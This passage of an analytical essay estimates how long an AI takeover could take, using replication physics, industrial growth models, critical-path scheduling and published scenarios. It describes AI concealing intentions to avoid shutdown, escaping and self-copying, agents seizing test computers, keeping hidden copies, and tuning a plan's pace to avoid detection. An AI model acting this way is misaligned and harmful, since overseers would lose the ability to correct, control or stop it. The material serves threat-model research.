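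The case also supports Yudkowsky on an important point. The vaccine regulators authorised in December had the design scientists had settled on in January. The testing in between confirmed the design without improving it. Someone who already knew it would work could have started using it in February.

But nobody knew that. The design relied on years of earlier work on related viruses and on messenger RNA technology, which *Contra EY* traces back 36 years. Other experienced teams chose designs that turned out badly. Merck abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021 after disappointing early trials. CureVac's first vaccine used the same basic technology as Moderna's but was only about 48 per cent effective. An AI acting without permission could skip the trials, but it would lose the information they provide. It might accept that loss if it could try again after a failure. If a failed attempt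 would reveal its plan, it would need to be much more confident in its design.

### Whether such machines are possible

Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so machines of this general kind are possible. The fastest known bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes (Freitas 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*). But each species can live only on certain foods and within a limited range of temperature and acidity.

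Yudkowsky's plan ends with the more ambitious step of building machines from strongly bonded materials such as diamond. He expects these to outperform bacteria as aeroplanes outperform birds. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who analysed such machines in detail in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody has built a molecular factory, but according to Freitas, Drexler calculated that one could make its own mass of products in about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes).

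Chemists have disputed whether anyone could build Drexler's molecular machines. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical arm could not put individual atoms in place, because the arm's own atoms would take up too much room and stick to the ones it was carrying. Drexler replied that he had never proposed placing atoms this way, and that every living cell contains machinery that joins molecules in a programmed order. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make.

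The exchange matters for timing because Yudkowsky's plan has to get from machines that work in water to machines that don't. That would take several generations of tools that nobody has designed in working detail. Drexler's calculations support the claim that physics allows the final machine, but they don't show how many intermediate machines would be needed or how often each would fail. Freitas, who worked in this field and took its dangers seriously, thought that replicators able to live on all kinds of natural matter could emerge only after a long period of deliberate effort. He was thinking of human effort, so a superintelligence might need less time. To complete the plan in a week, it would have to get through all these generations in about three days.

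### From a gram to a thousand tonnes

A few days' deliveries from a laboratory would contain very little material, so the plan also depends on how fast the first machines can multiply. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, the time it takes to grow from a starting mass *M*₀ to a final mass *M* is:

time = *d* × log₂(*M*/*M*₀)

Growing from one gram of machines to a thousand tonnes is a billionfold increase, which takes about 30 doublings (log₂ of a billion is 29.9), whatever the machines are. The table shows how long that would take at several speeds. The fruit fly row comes from a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for Forethought by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The commenter suggests using fast-growing organisms instead of conventional robots.

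| What is doubling | Doubling time | Thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's theoretical molecular factory | 17 minutes | about 8 hours |
| The fastest bacteria | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| A machine that copies itself daily | one day | 30 days |
| Fruit flies under good conditions | one to three days | one to three months |
| An economy of robots and factories | one year | 30 years |

The starting amount matters much less than the doubling time. A tonne of machines would need ten doublings to reach a thousand tonnes, which would take a third of the time needed when starting from a gram. Freitas estimates that a simple self-copying assembler would need at least 70 million atoms. Starting from one assembler of that size would add about 49 doublings to reach a gram, or about 16 hours at 20 minutes per doubling.

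Hanson did a similar calculation when he argued with Yudkowsky. He guessed that an unimportant AI would have to double its capability about 60 times before it could take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double every 2.8 hours.

Steady doubling is also an ideal case. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would produce a billion descendants in ten hours only if all of them had enough food and room. In a growing mass of machines, often only those at the edge can reach fresh material, and Freitas notes that growth then becomes much slower than exponential. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that machines eventually wear out or get damaged. Their owner might also move them to other work once there were enough of them.

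Shortages of some chemical elements cause further delays. Freitas compared the elements in published designs for molecular machines with those available in living things and in rock. Sulphur was the scarcest, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, so a copy that would otherwise take ten hours could take up to 17 days. A designer could probably avoid most of this delay by using less sulphur.

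### Energy and heat

Faster copying also releases heat faster. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building with molecular machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product, unless the designer made efficiency a priority. The last doubling on the way to a thousand tonnes has to produce 500 tonnes, so it releases:

500,000 kg × 100 MJ/kg = 5 × 10^13 joules

If the last doubling takes 20 minutes, the machines need 42 gigawatts, roughly the electrical output of 40 large nuclear reactors. Freitas puts bright sunlight at up to 400 watts per square metre, so machines running on sunlight would have to cover more than 100 square kilometres even if they wasted none of it. With a doubling time of one day, the power falls to about 580 megawatts, and 1.4 square kilometres of sunlight would be enough. Growing a thousand tonnes of machines in a month is therefore much easier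 than growing them in ten hours, which requires an enormous supply of power or fuel already in place.

Freitas considered a more extreme case, "grey goo", in which self-copying machines consume all life on the Earth's surface. He calculated that, ignoring heat, a single machine and its copies could do this in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, if each took 100 seconds to copy itself. But the machines would also have to travel, and if they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to cover the globe. Starting from many places would take much less time, but something would first have to carry them there.

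Heat is the stricter limit. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore the total heat released divided by the extra power that the warmer Earth can radiate:

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *P*)

Here *E* is the heat, *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is its surface temperature in kelvins and *P* is the power it absorbs from the sun. The constants *ε* and *σ* describe how well a surface radiates heat. Freitas finds that, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the machines would need about 20 months if they warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C. Going faster would make the planet hotter and the process easier to notice.

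The result depends heavily on efficiency, because the time is proportional to the heat released. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling would take about two months. At 0.1 megajoules, which Drexler thought possible in principle, it would take about 14 hours, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Freitas estimates that plants use only about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Hal Finney criticised him for imagining that defensive machines could check every cell on the planet while hostile ones could not even match the efficiency of green plants. Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed this criticism. McCluskey (2000) questioned Freitas's assumption that the heat would slow the machines by forcing them to work at higher temperatures.

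These criticisms weaken the 20-month figure, which has only limited relevance to a decisive plan anyway. In one of Freitas's examples, global heating starts to slow the machines when their total mass reaches about 50 million tonnes. A plan that needed a thousand tonnes would finish long before that. Its limits would be local supplies of energy and material, and whether anybody could build the first machine.

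### Factories that build factories

Estimates for machines that people already know how to build are much slower. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes no other technological progress. (Claude helped with all aspects of the project, and the appendices are largely its work.)

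Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Making steel takes ore and electricity, making machinery takes steel, and building a steelworks takes machinery. With the equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out, these tables determine the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In a simplified economy with only one industry, the growth rate *g* would be:

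*g* = (1 − *a* − *w*) / *k*

In this equation, *a* is the share of output used up as materials, *w* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of the equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year. Suppose that 50 cents of each dollar of output goes to materials and 10 cents to replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves 40 cents for expansion. If it takes 50 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, growth is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 per year, and the economy doubles in about ten months. Binder does this calculation for all the industries at once.

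The robots are cheap by comparison. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it produces about $260,000 worth of labour a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The economy can't double in six weeks, though, because the robots also need mines, power stations and buildings. The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times and shows how they change as he adds each complication.

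| What the calculation includes | Factories staffed day and night, with normal stops | Every factory running every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to people instead of growth | 26 months | 15 months |

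Even the most extreme case, with free labour and factories that never stop, gives a doubling time of six months. A doubling time of one day would need another 180-fold speed-up. Binder expects better technology to raise the growth rate, so he treats his figures as conservative. He finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because a power station takes a long time to pay for its own replacement.

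Construction time alone rules out very short doubling times for conventional factories. Most take one to two years to build, and Tesla's plant in Shanghai, one of the fastest, took 168 days. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could cut construction time to three to six months.

Growth would also start slowly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) models what would happen if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today. Investors would compete for machine tools, construction workers and other scarce inputs, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That is much faster than the 30 years in *Contra EY*, but still hundreds of times too slow for a plan that has to finish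 in days.

Experience might shorten the doubling times as the robot population grew. Each doubling of a manufacturer's total output to date usually makes the next unit cheaper by a similar percentage, a pattern known as Wright's law. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from every robot it built, it would reach any given level of efficiency with a tenth as many robots. That would save a little over three doublings, or about three years at the initial pace. After that one-time gain, further improvements would again depend on how many more robots it built.

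Critics doubt that growth would reach even Binder's rates. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and found most unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. An Effective Altruism Forum introduction to Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but argues that his analysis shows very little about how likely one is.

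Other objections concern particular materials and jobs. A reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, and gold is important in electronics. Binder replies to worries about minerals in general that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. He also thinks that jobs AI cannot do would do little to slow growth. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. These disputes matter a great deal for the economy over the next few decades, but they hardly affect whether a takeoff could happen in days, because even Binder's highest growth rate is far too slow for that.

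An AI in a hurry would therefore try to use factories that already exist. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who argues that this is much harder than it sounds. Even a highly automated factory makes a specific set of products. People have to supply its raw materials, finish or test what comes out, and adjust its machines before it can make anything else. An AI that took over the factory's computers would control only part of this process. It could instead pay the owners to make what it wanted, but it would still have to wait while they changed the equipment.

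The same commenter estimates that a chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to get from raw material to finished product, even in a factory already set up to make it. A superintelligence could presumably redesign the process, but the factory would then need new machines, which also take time to build.

How much physical infrastructure an AI would need to build depends on its goals. An AI that intended to survive without people would have to replace the supply chains that provide its electricity, chips and spare parts. *Contra EY* gives the example of a pencil, which requires timber, graphite, rubber and metal from several countries and the work of millions of people. An AI that was content to let people keep running these industries, or that did not care about its own survival, would not need to replace them. It could also plan to use goods that people have already made, since a part in stock can arrive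 the next day, while one that requires a new factory may take a year.

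## How the steps combine into a plan, and which one sets its length

A deployment plan is the sequence of actions that an AI, or people using it, would take to turn its abilities into a decisive effect on the world. Some steps may take minutes on a computer network, and others may take months in a factory. The plan's total length depends on which steps can happen at the same time and which have to wait for others.

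### The critical path

Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the critical path. James Kelley of Remington Rand and Morgan Walker of DuPont developed the method in the late 1950s to schedule work at chemical plants. To use it, a planner works out when each step can finish:

finish time = length of the step + latest finish time among the steps it waits for

The shortest possible length of the plan is the time from its start until its last step finishes. The table shows an invented example, first at ordinary speed and then with every step except delivery running 1,000 times as fast.

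| Step | Can start after | Ordinary length | Length with fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design a device | | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| B. Wait for the parts | A | 30 days | 30 days |
| C. Prepare a site | A | 20 days | 29 minutes |
| D. Assemble the device | B and C | 5 days | 7 minutes |
| E. Use the device | D | 6 hours | 22 seconds |
| Whole plan | | 45 days 6 hours | 30 days 22 minutes |

The five steps ordinarily take 65 days in total, but the plan takes only 45 because people can prepare the site while they wait for the parts. Making four of the steps a thousand times as fast shortens the plan by only a third. Making those four steps instant would save another 22 minutes.

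Speeding up the slowest step shortens the plan only until another chain of steps becomes the longest. Suppose the parts arrive in one day instead of 30 and everything else takes its ordinary time. Preparing the site is then the longest wait, and the plan takes 35 days, only ten fewer than before, even though delivery is 29 days faster.

Real plans also run late. If assembly needs ten parts and each has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. Ordering every part from two independent suppliers raises that to 90 per cent. If the device has a 50 per cent chance of failing on each attempt, and every new attempt needs new parts, the plan takes about 80 days on average.

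A superintelligence would not have to follow this plan. It could order likely parts before finishing the design, use parts already in stock or choose a plan that needs no device. But a plan that depends on something nobody has made yet includes a lead time, the delay between ordering the thing and receiving it, and faster thinking shortens only part of that delay.

### Preparation and the final act

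Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right took ten minutes, or four years if one counts the preparation. On 3 September 1967, drivers stopped at 4:50 in the morning, crossed to the other side of the road and set off again at 5:00. Parliament had voted for the change four years earlier, and officials had used the time to rebuild junctions, make new signs and teach people what to do.

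The same ambiguity affects claims about AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a takeover in phases, which include these three:

1. Recursive self-improvement. The AI does most of the work of improving itself and becomes strongly superintelligent.
2. Covert preparation. The AI works out a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals, and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down.
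3. Overt implementation. The AI has become so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it pursues its goals openly.

Suppose self-improvement takes ten months, preparation takes six months and open action takes six hours. People who saw only the open action would say that the AI took over in an afternoon, but the whole process would have taken about 16 months, nearly 2,000 times as long.

The phases can overlap, which shortens the total. An AI might start preparing before it is superintelligent, as long as the preparation is within its abilities. If the last four months of self-improvement in this example were also the first four months of preparation, the total would fall from 16 months to 12.

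How much time defenders have depends on when they notice. In the five-step plan above, defenders who become suspicious when the parts arrive on day 40 have more than five days to intervene, but those who notice only when the device is in use have less than six hours. A short final act is therefore dangerous even if the whole plan took years, but it is weak evidence that an AI could go from human-level ability to a decisive effect in hours.

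### How published scenarios divide the time

*AI 2027* has the clearest timetable. 80,000 Hours summarises it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. The AI improves rapidly for about a year, then spends about two and a half years gaining political influence and helping people build robots and factories. In the ending where it takes over, it attacks in mid-2030 and most people die within hours.

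Those last hours come only after years of preparation, because the AI waits until robots can keep its computers running. Building a robot economy therefore sets the length of the plan. People do much of this work willingly because they believe the AI is on their side. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that their first aim was to have a concrete scenario. It shows how the steps could fit together, but the length of each step is an assumption.

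Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, spends 16 hours working on hard math problems on 200,000 chips and forms its own plans during that time. The events that follow take far longer. Sable escapes from its developer, works through people and companies, and causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on its help. It becomes a full superintelligence only late in the story.

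Yudkowsky and Soares present this plan as a detailed example, not a prediction, and it is much slower than Yudkowsky's one-week plan of 2008. Thinking is the only part that takes just hours, and it also has the fewest physical delays.

Other fiction has similar time spans. In *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, imagines a takeover within two years.

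Christiano gave the most recent detailed warning in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In the text he published with Wiblin, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals have as much control over events as people do today, and that nobody can stop them.

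These figures are estimates of when a takeover might happen, not of how long it would take. A takeover eight months from now could follow five months of ordinary progress, two months of rapid self-improvement and one month of action. It could also be the result of a plan that had been running for all eight months.

For the improvement phase, Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in just a few months, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. According to thezvi, he also said in an interview that ten years of AI progress might happen in one year. That would be a tenfold speed-up, while fitting the same progress into a day would require a 3,650-fold speed-up.

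He bases this partly on mathematics. BetaKit (2026) reports his argument that AI-driven advances in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, and that machine learning might see a similar jump. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and needs more compute. A mathematician can often check a proof without running an experiment, so the critical path in mathematics can be almost entirely thinking. An AI developer has to train a model to find out how good it is, which adds time.

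Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines how Christiano thinks such a takeover could proceed:

1. AI agents inside a company take control of its systems.
2. They copy themselves to computers outside the company.
3. Billions of superhuman copies take over infrastructure that runs on the internet.
4. They overthrow the US government.

Copying at that scale may be the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI's estimate of demand for AI output is equivalent to 4 million to 76 million copies of Claude Opus 5 running at once. A billion copies would need 13 to 250 times as much computing capacity, unless each copy were smaller or more efficient. BetaKit reports that Christiano said billions of such systems could be possible in four years, so a takeover in 2027 would probably involve fewer.

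The first step is plausible even without billions of copies. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took over the computers running their test. Christiano argues that a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that these agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. thezvi thinks many people will disagree about whether such an incident could grow into a takeover. He points out that agents might stop seeking further control once they had secured a high score.

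The table compares how the authors divide the time.

| Scenario | AI improvement | Preparation | Final act | Step that must be fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | about a year | about two and a half years | hours | AI research |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 hours of reasoning, with superintelligence much later | far longer than the reasoning | no single short act | reasoning |
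| Christiano's lectures | a few months | no length given | no length given | AI research |

Of these scenarios, only *AI 2027* includes a final act that lasts hours, and none completes the whole process in days. The scenarios are not independent evidence, since the people who wrote them know each other's work and share many assumptions. Others doubt that even the improvement phase will happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent.

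### Plans made by people

People might also want an AI to do something fast and decisive. Yudkowsky popularised the term "pivotal act" for one decisive action that ends a danger, in this case the danger that somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence. His usual example is using an AI to destroy all the chips that could be used to train one, which he offers as a stand-in for whatever milder act would work.

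The commenter quoted in *Contra EY* on factories argues that intelligence would not be the main constraint on such an act. In their engineering experience, finding a solution takes less than 1 per cent of the effort, and nearly all the rest goes into making it work. If the same is true of the time, an AI that found the solution instantly would shorten a five-year project by at most about 18 days.

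The commenter divides the remaining work into stages. Someone has to design the machines, then design and build the equipment to make them. Standard electronic components normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and during the chip shortage some took a year or more. If the finished machine failed because a contractor had wired it wrongly, the project would have to find the fault, and possibly order new parts and wait again.

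One order and one reorder at 12 to 15 weeks each would take about six months, not counting the time to build or test anything. An AI could reduce the risk by ordering spares and writing better instructions, and it could avoid custom equipment. But people could still make mistakes when building even a perfect design.

Governments and competitors could react during those months. A new factory needs permits, contractors and a lot of money, and its employees may talk. The commenter expects competitors to try to hire the staff or steal the technology. Another participant thought the nearest state would seize the project as soon as it learned what the project had.

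A pivotal act must also affect every dangerous project. A campaign that persuades Americans to oppose AI research would not stop a programme run by another state. Computers that are not connected to the internet are hard to attack remotely, and most organisations keep backups. The commenter gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed perhaps only 10 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges, even though its makers knew exactly which equipment they were targeting.

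This is a strong objection to a small company's plan to act in secret within days. It is weaker against a government, which already has factories and legal authority and doesn't face a company's risk that the state will seize its project. A government might also end the danger through inspections or a treaty, without building a new machine. It would still have to persuade other states, and using AI to draft the treaty in minutes would not make them sign sooner.

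The commenter accepts that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world. But they argue that it would first need time for people to build the machinery it lacks, whether it is hostile or working for its developers. A hostile AI may need less time because it has fewer conditions to meet. As long as nobody can stop it, it does not have to avoid harming people, obey the law or stop every other project.

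### One timetable under three sets of assumptions

The table combines the steps for an AI that is already far beyond human ability. The timeline starts when the AI begins to plan. "Measured" means somebody has observed a similar step taking about that long, though in a different setting and usually without advanced AI. Each total assumes the steps happen one after another.

| Assumptions | Step | Time | Basis |
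|---|---|---|---|
| Software steps only | Work out a plan | 11 hours | conjectured |
| | Find a way into the target's systems | 3 days | measured in the Hugging Face incident |
| | Gain control of groups of machines | up to 13 hours | measured in the Hugging Face incident |
| | Act on many machines at once | 10 minutes | measured for the Slammer worm |
| | Total | about 4 days | |
| Existing factories and willing people | Work out a plan | 11 hours | conjectured |
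| | Go through ten rounds of laboratory tests | 40 days | time per round based on advertised turnaround, number of rounds conjectured |
| | Make and check the first batch | 42 days | measured for Moderna's vaccine |
| | Deliver and use the product | 1 day | conjectured |
| | Total | about 12 weeks | |
| New self-replicating technology | Work out a plan | 11 hours | conjectured |
| | Build and test a hundred successive versions | 400 days | time per round based on advertised turnaround, number of rounds conjectured |
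| | Grow from a gram to a thousand tonnes | 30 days | conjectured, at one doubling a day |
| | Spread around the world on the wind | 30 days | calculated by Freitas |
| | Total | about 15 months | |

Thinking takes up very little of this time. An AI that planned instantly would shorten the software plan by about 11 per cent, the factory plan by half a per cent and the self-replicating plan by a tenth of a per cent.

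The totals depend heavily on a few entries. An AI that already knew a weakness in its target's systems could skip the three-day search and finish the software plan in about a day. If it also had a plan ready, it might need only hours. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked one company. A plan that required access to many well-defended organisations could take much longer, although the AI could attack them at the same time.

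With factories, a plan could take a few days if it used only goods already in stock. Needing a new kind of chip would add 14 to 24 weeks, by the commenter's estimate. If the chips couldn't be ordered until the tests ended, and making them replaced the 42-day batch, the whole plan would take about 20 to 30 weeks.

The self-replicating plan has the widest range of possible lengths. If the first version works and doubles every 20 minutes, planning, building and growth together take about five days. If it has to spread on the wind from a single place, the total rises to about five weeks. If the technology needs research that would take people decades, the plan would still take years even if that research were done ten times faster. The number of failed versions matters most, and nobody can measure it until a version works.

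Only the software plan can be completed in days according to mostly measured times, but those times come from events that were far from decisive. Slammer disrupted services without gaining control of any institution, and the agents in July 2026 lost their access after about two days. To have a lasting effect through software alone, an AI would have to control something that already has power over people or objects, such as an army's communications, a fleet of drones or a government that trusts its advice.

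That could become easier over time. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects more powerful AI to be able to take over robots and other infrastructure. As people build more of these machines and connect them to networks, an AI could do more without waiting for a factory. A plan that takes years today because nobody has built the robots it needs might take days once people have built them for their own purposes.

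The timetable also leaves out the time it takes to create the superintelligence. In the published models, that takes about a year or longer from their various starting points, so even the four-day software plan would probably take more than a year to get from human-level AI to a decisive effect.

### When speed would matter to the planner

A plan can be slow as long as it finishes before anyone who notices it can stop it. If a government needs three months to agree on a response, a plan that needs two more months after it becomes visible will succeed, but a plan that needs only one more minute may fail if an automatic safeguard reacts in five seconds.

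An AI could also gain time by slowing the human response. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not know whether the AI, its developer or the government was causing the trouble. This confusion would give the AI more time to act, so a slower plan could succeed.

Going faster may make a plan easier to notice, because large orders, sudden movements of money and unusual network traffic attract attention. The table shows a hypothetical plan that takes 180 days at its normal pace, with a 0.1 per cent chance each day that somebody notices and stops it. In this example, doubling the pace quadruples that daily chance. The last column adds a 0.4 per cent chance each day that something else ends the plan, such as a rival acting first or the developer replacing the AI with a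 newer model.

| Pace | Length | Daily chance of detection | Chance of finishing if detection is the only danger | Chance of finishing with both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of normal | 720 days | 0.006% | 96% | 5% |
| normal | 180 days | 0.1% | 84% | 41% |
| twice normal | 90 days | 0.4% | 70% | 49% |
| ten times normal | 18 days | 10% | 15% | 14% |

If detection is the only danger, the AI does best by going slowly. When the second danger is included, it does best at about twice the normal pace, and going much faster or slower than that lowers its chances. This result depends on how much a faster pace raises the chance of detection. If doubling the pace less than doubled the daily chance of detection, the AI would do best by going as fast as it could. That may be true of a final act on computer networks, where people need hours to understand what is happening.

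Rivals are the strongest reason for an AI to hurry. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence could probably get what it wants, assuming it has no intellectual peers. An AI with a three-month lead over the next project would lose that advantage if it spent six months preparing, unless it slowed the other project or reached an agreement with it.

People face the same pressure. Christiano worries that a developer might discover that its AI is dangerous after another country has stolen the model. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that developers should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise a developer that wanted to stop might keep going because its rival had not stopped. A government could likewise rush into a pivotal act it would have prepared more carefully if it had felt safe.

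An AI without close rivals might prefer to wait. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that scenarios about sudden takeovers overlook what a digital mind that does not age can gain from patience. While it waited, people might give it more responsibility, build more robots and come to depend on it. The AI in *AI 2027* waits about two and a half years for these reasons.

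Waiting for decades would be much harder for current models. Developers replace them within months or a few years, and a successor might have different goals or be better at detecting deception. A model could try to influence its successor or keep a hidden copy running, but either attempt would give people another chance to discover it. The model might therefore have to act before it was replaced, even if waiting would otherwise improve its plan.

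## What evidence would show how fast an AI could act

Much of the disagreement about whether a takeoff could happen in days or hours is over six quantities that researchers could measure. The table gives the best value so far for each, and the values that would fit a takeoff of twelve hours, three days or ten months. The rows on generation time, gain and laboratories assume that a takeoff needs ten rounds that each double the AI's ability, unless the row gives a different gain. The other two rows assume ten years of progress at the old pace.

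| Quantity | How to measure it | Best value so far | Twelve hours | Three days | Ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time for pretraining | time from an idea to a new model in use | three months or more for the run alone | 72 minutes | 7 hours | 30 days |
| Generation time for post-training | the same | not public | 72 minutes | 7 hours | 30 days |
| Gain per round | give each AI and its predecessor the same research and compute | about 5% in a contest to train a small model | thousandfold in one round | tenfold in each one-day round | doubling in each 30-day round |
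| Highest possible speed-up with fixed compute | give researchers different amounts of compute at random | about 30-fold in one model | 7,300-fold | 1,200-fold | 12-fold |
| Time for a whole project | time from the first instruction to a result people accept | 11 days for a job of about a year | 18 minutes for a 90-day job | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |
| Laboratory cycle | time from a design to a tested result | about 4.5 hours in one robotic laboratory | 72 minutes | 7 hours | 30 days |

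A takeoff's length depends on its slowest unavoidable step. At current values, the robotic laboratory is fast enough for a three-day plan with ten rounds of tests. The compute limit and the project time would allow a ten-month takeoff, but pretraining is too slow even for that.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of people improving a training method comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In an April note, METR (2026) examined the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up.

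These figures give real values for generation time and gain per round. A new record came about every nine days and made training 4.6 per cent faster on average, so speed doubled about every four and a half months. Training time was not the main limit, because one machine could complete about 9,000 runs of 86 seconds in nine days. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. This supports the case for a fast takeoff, since an AI that thinks faster could shorten the search for ideas more easily than it could shorten a long training run.

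The contest's official history credits four of the records to AI agents working with people. METR thought none of the four contained a deep new idea, but the same was true of many recent human records. One agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Nobody has published how many attempts the agents made or how much compute they used.

METR then ran its own experiment, described in a July note (METR, 2026). The note defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. Interviews with two contributors suggested that a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models the 78th record to improve. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real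 improvements, but no agent had a horizon above about $3,000, so beyond an improvement of about 1 per cent, a person would achieve more for the same money.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which gave agents constant access to the chips and encouraged them to test too much. If experiments also took up that share of the time, agents that could think instantly would finish the work only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast.

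Newer models do better. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The starting method needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in the first day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the starting method and the human record. At its first-day pace, it would have halved the number of steps in about eight days. At its pace over the following week, halving them would take about 54 days, whereas a three-day takeoff would need a doubling every seven hours.

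Both tests may overstate what agents can do, because the agents' training data may have included information about later records. The contest is also far from frontier AI development, since its model has only 124 million parameters and a trick that helps at that size may do nothing for a model thousands of times larger. But some ideas do carry over. The speedrun produced Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that was later used to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

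### Taking compute away

Estimates of whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration use data from a period when developers were also buying far more compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI post, show how much this matters. They estimate the returns to research, *λ*/*β*, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. One of their methods compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of OpenAI's inputs:

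*λ*/*β* = *g*_A / (*εg*_K + (1 − *ε*)*g*_L)

Software grows 3-fold a year (a growth rate, *g*_A, of 1.1), compute 3.7-fold (*g*_K = 1.3) and staff 2.3-fold (*g*_L = 0.85). The share of research output due to compute, *ε*, is about 0.67. These values give returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

The other method, which measures research effort by counting published papers, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, all above the threshold. But in a software explosion, compute would stay fixed while the number of AI researchers grew. If compute contributes two thirds of research output, only a third of the returns remain, so the estimates from papers fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 and the one from OpenAI to about 0.3. The same data can therefore imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much research relies on compute.

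Ho and Whitfill propose to test this directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. If their figure of 0.67 is right, researchers with a tenth of the compute should produce about a fifth as much. If they did nearly as well as the others, compute would be a much weaker limit than the spending data suggest. AI agents would make good subjects, since an experimenter can give identical copies different budgets and repeat the test many times.

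The experiment would need to be very precise to distinguish a one-week takeoff from a one-day takeoff. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 and unlimited superintelligent researchers, software would progress about 30 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take four months. The table shows the elasticities that would allow other durations, using the same formula with equal weights for labour and compute.

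| Ten years of progress in | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|
| one year | 0.77 |
| four months | 0.83 |
| one week | 0.90 |
| one day | 0.92 |

Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of this elasticity were −0.10 and 2.58. Even a rough experiment could show which is more accurate, and so whether compute sets a limit at all.

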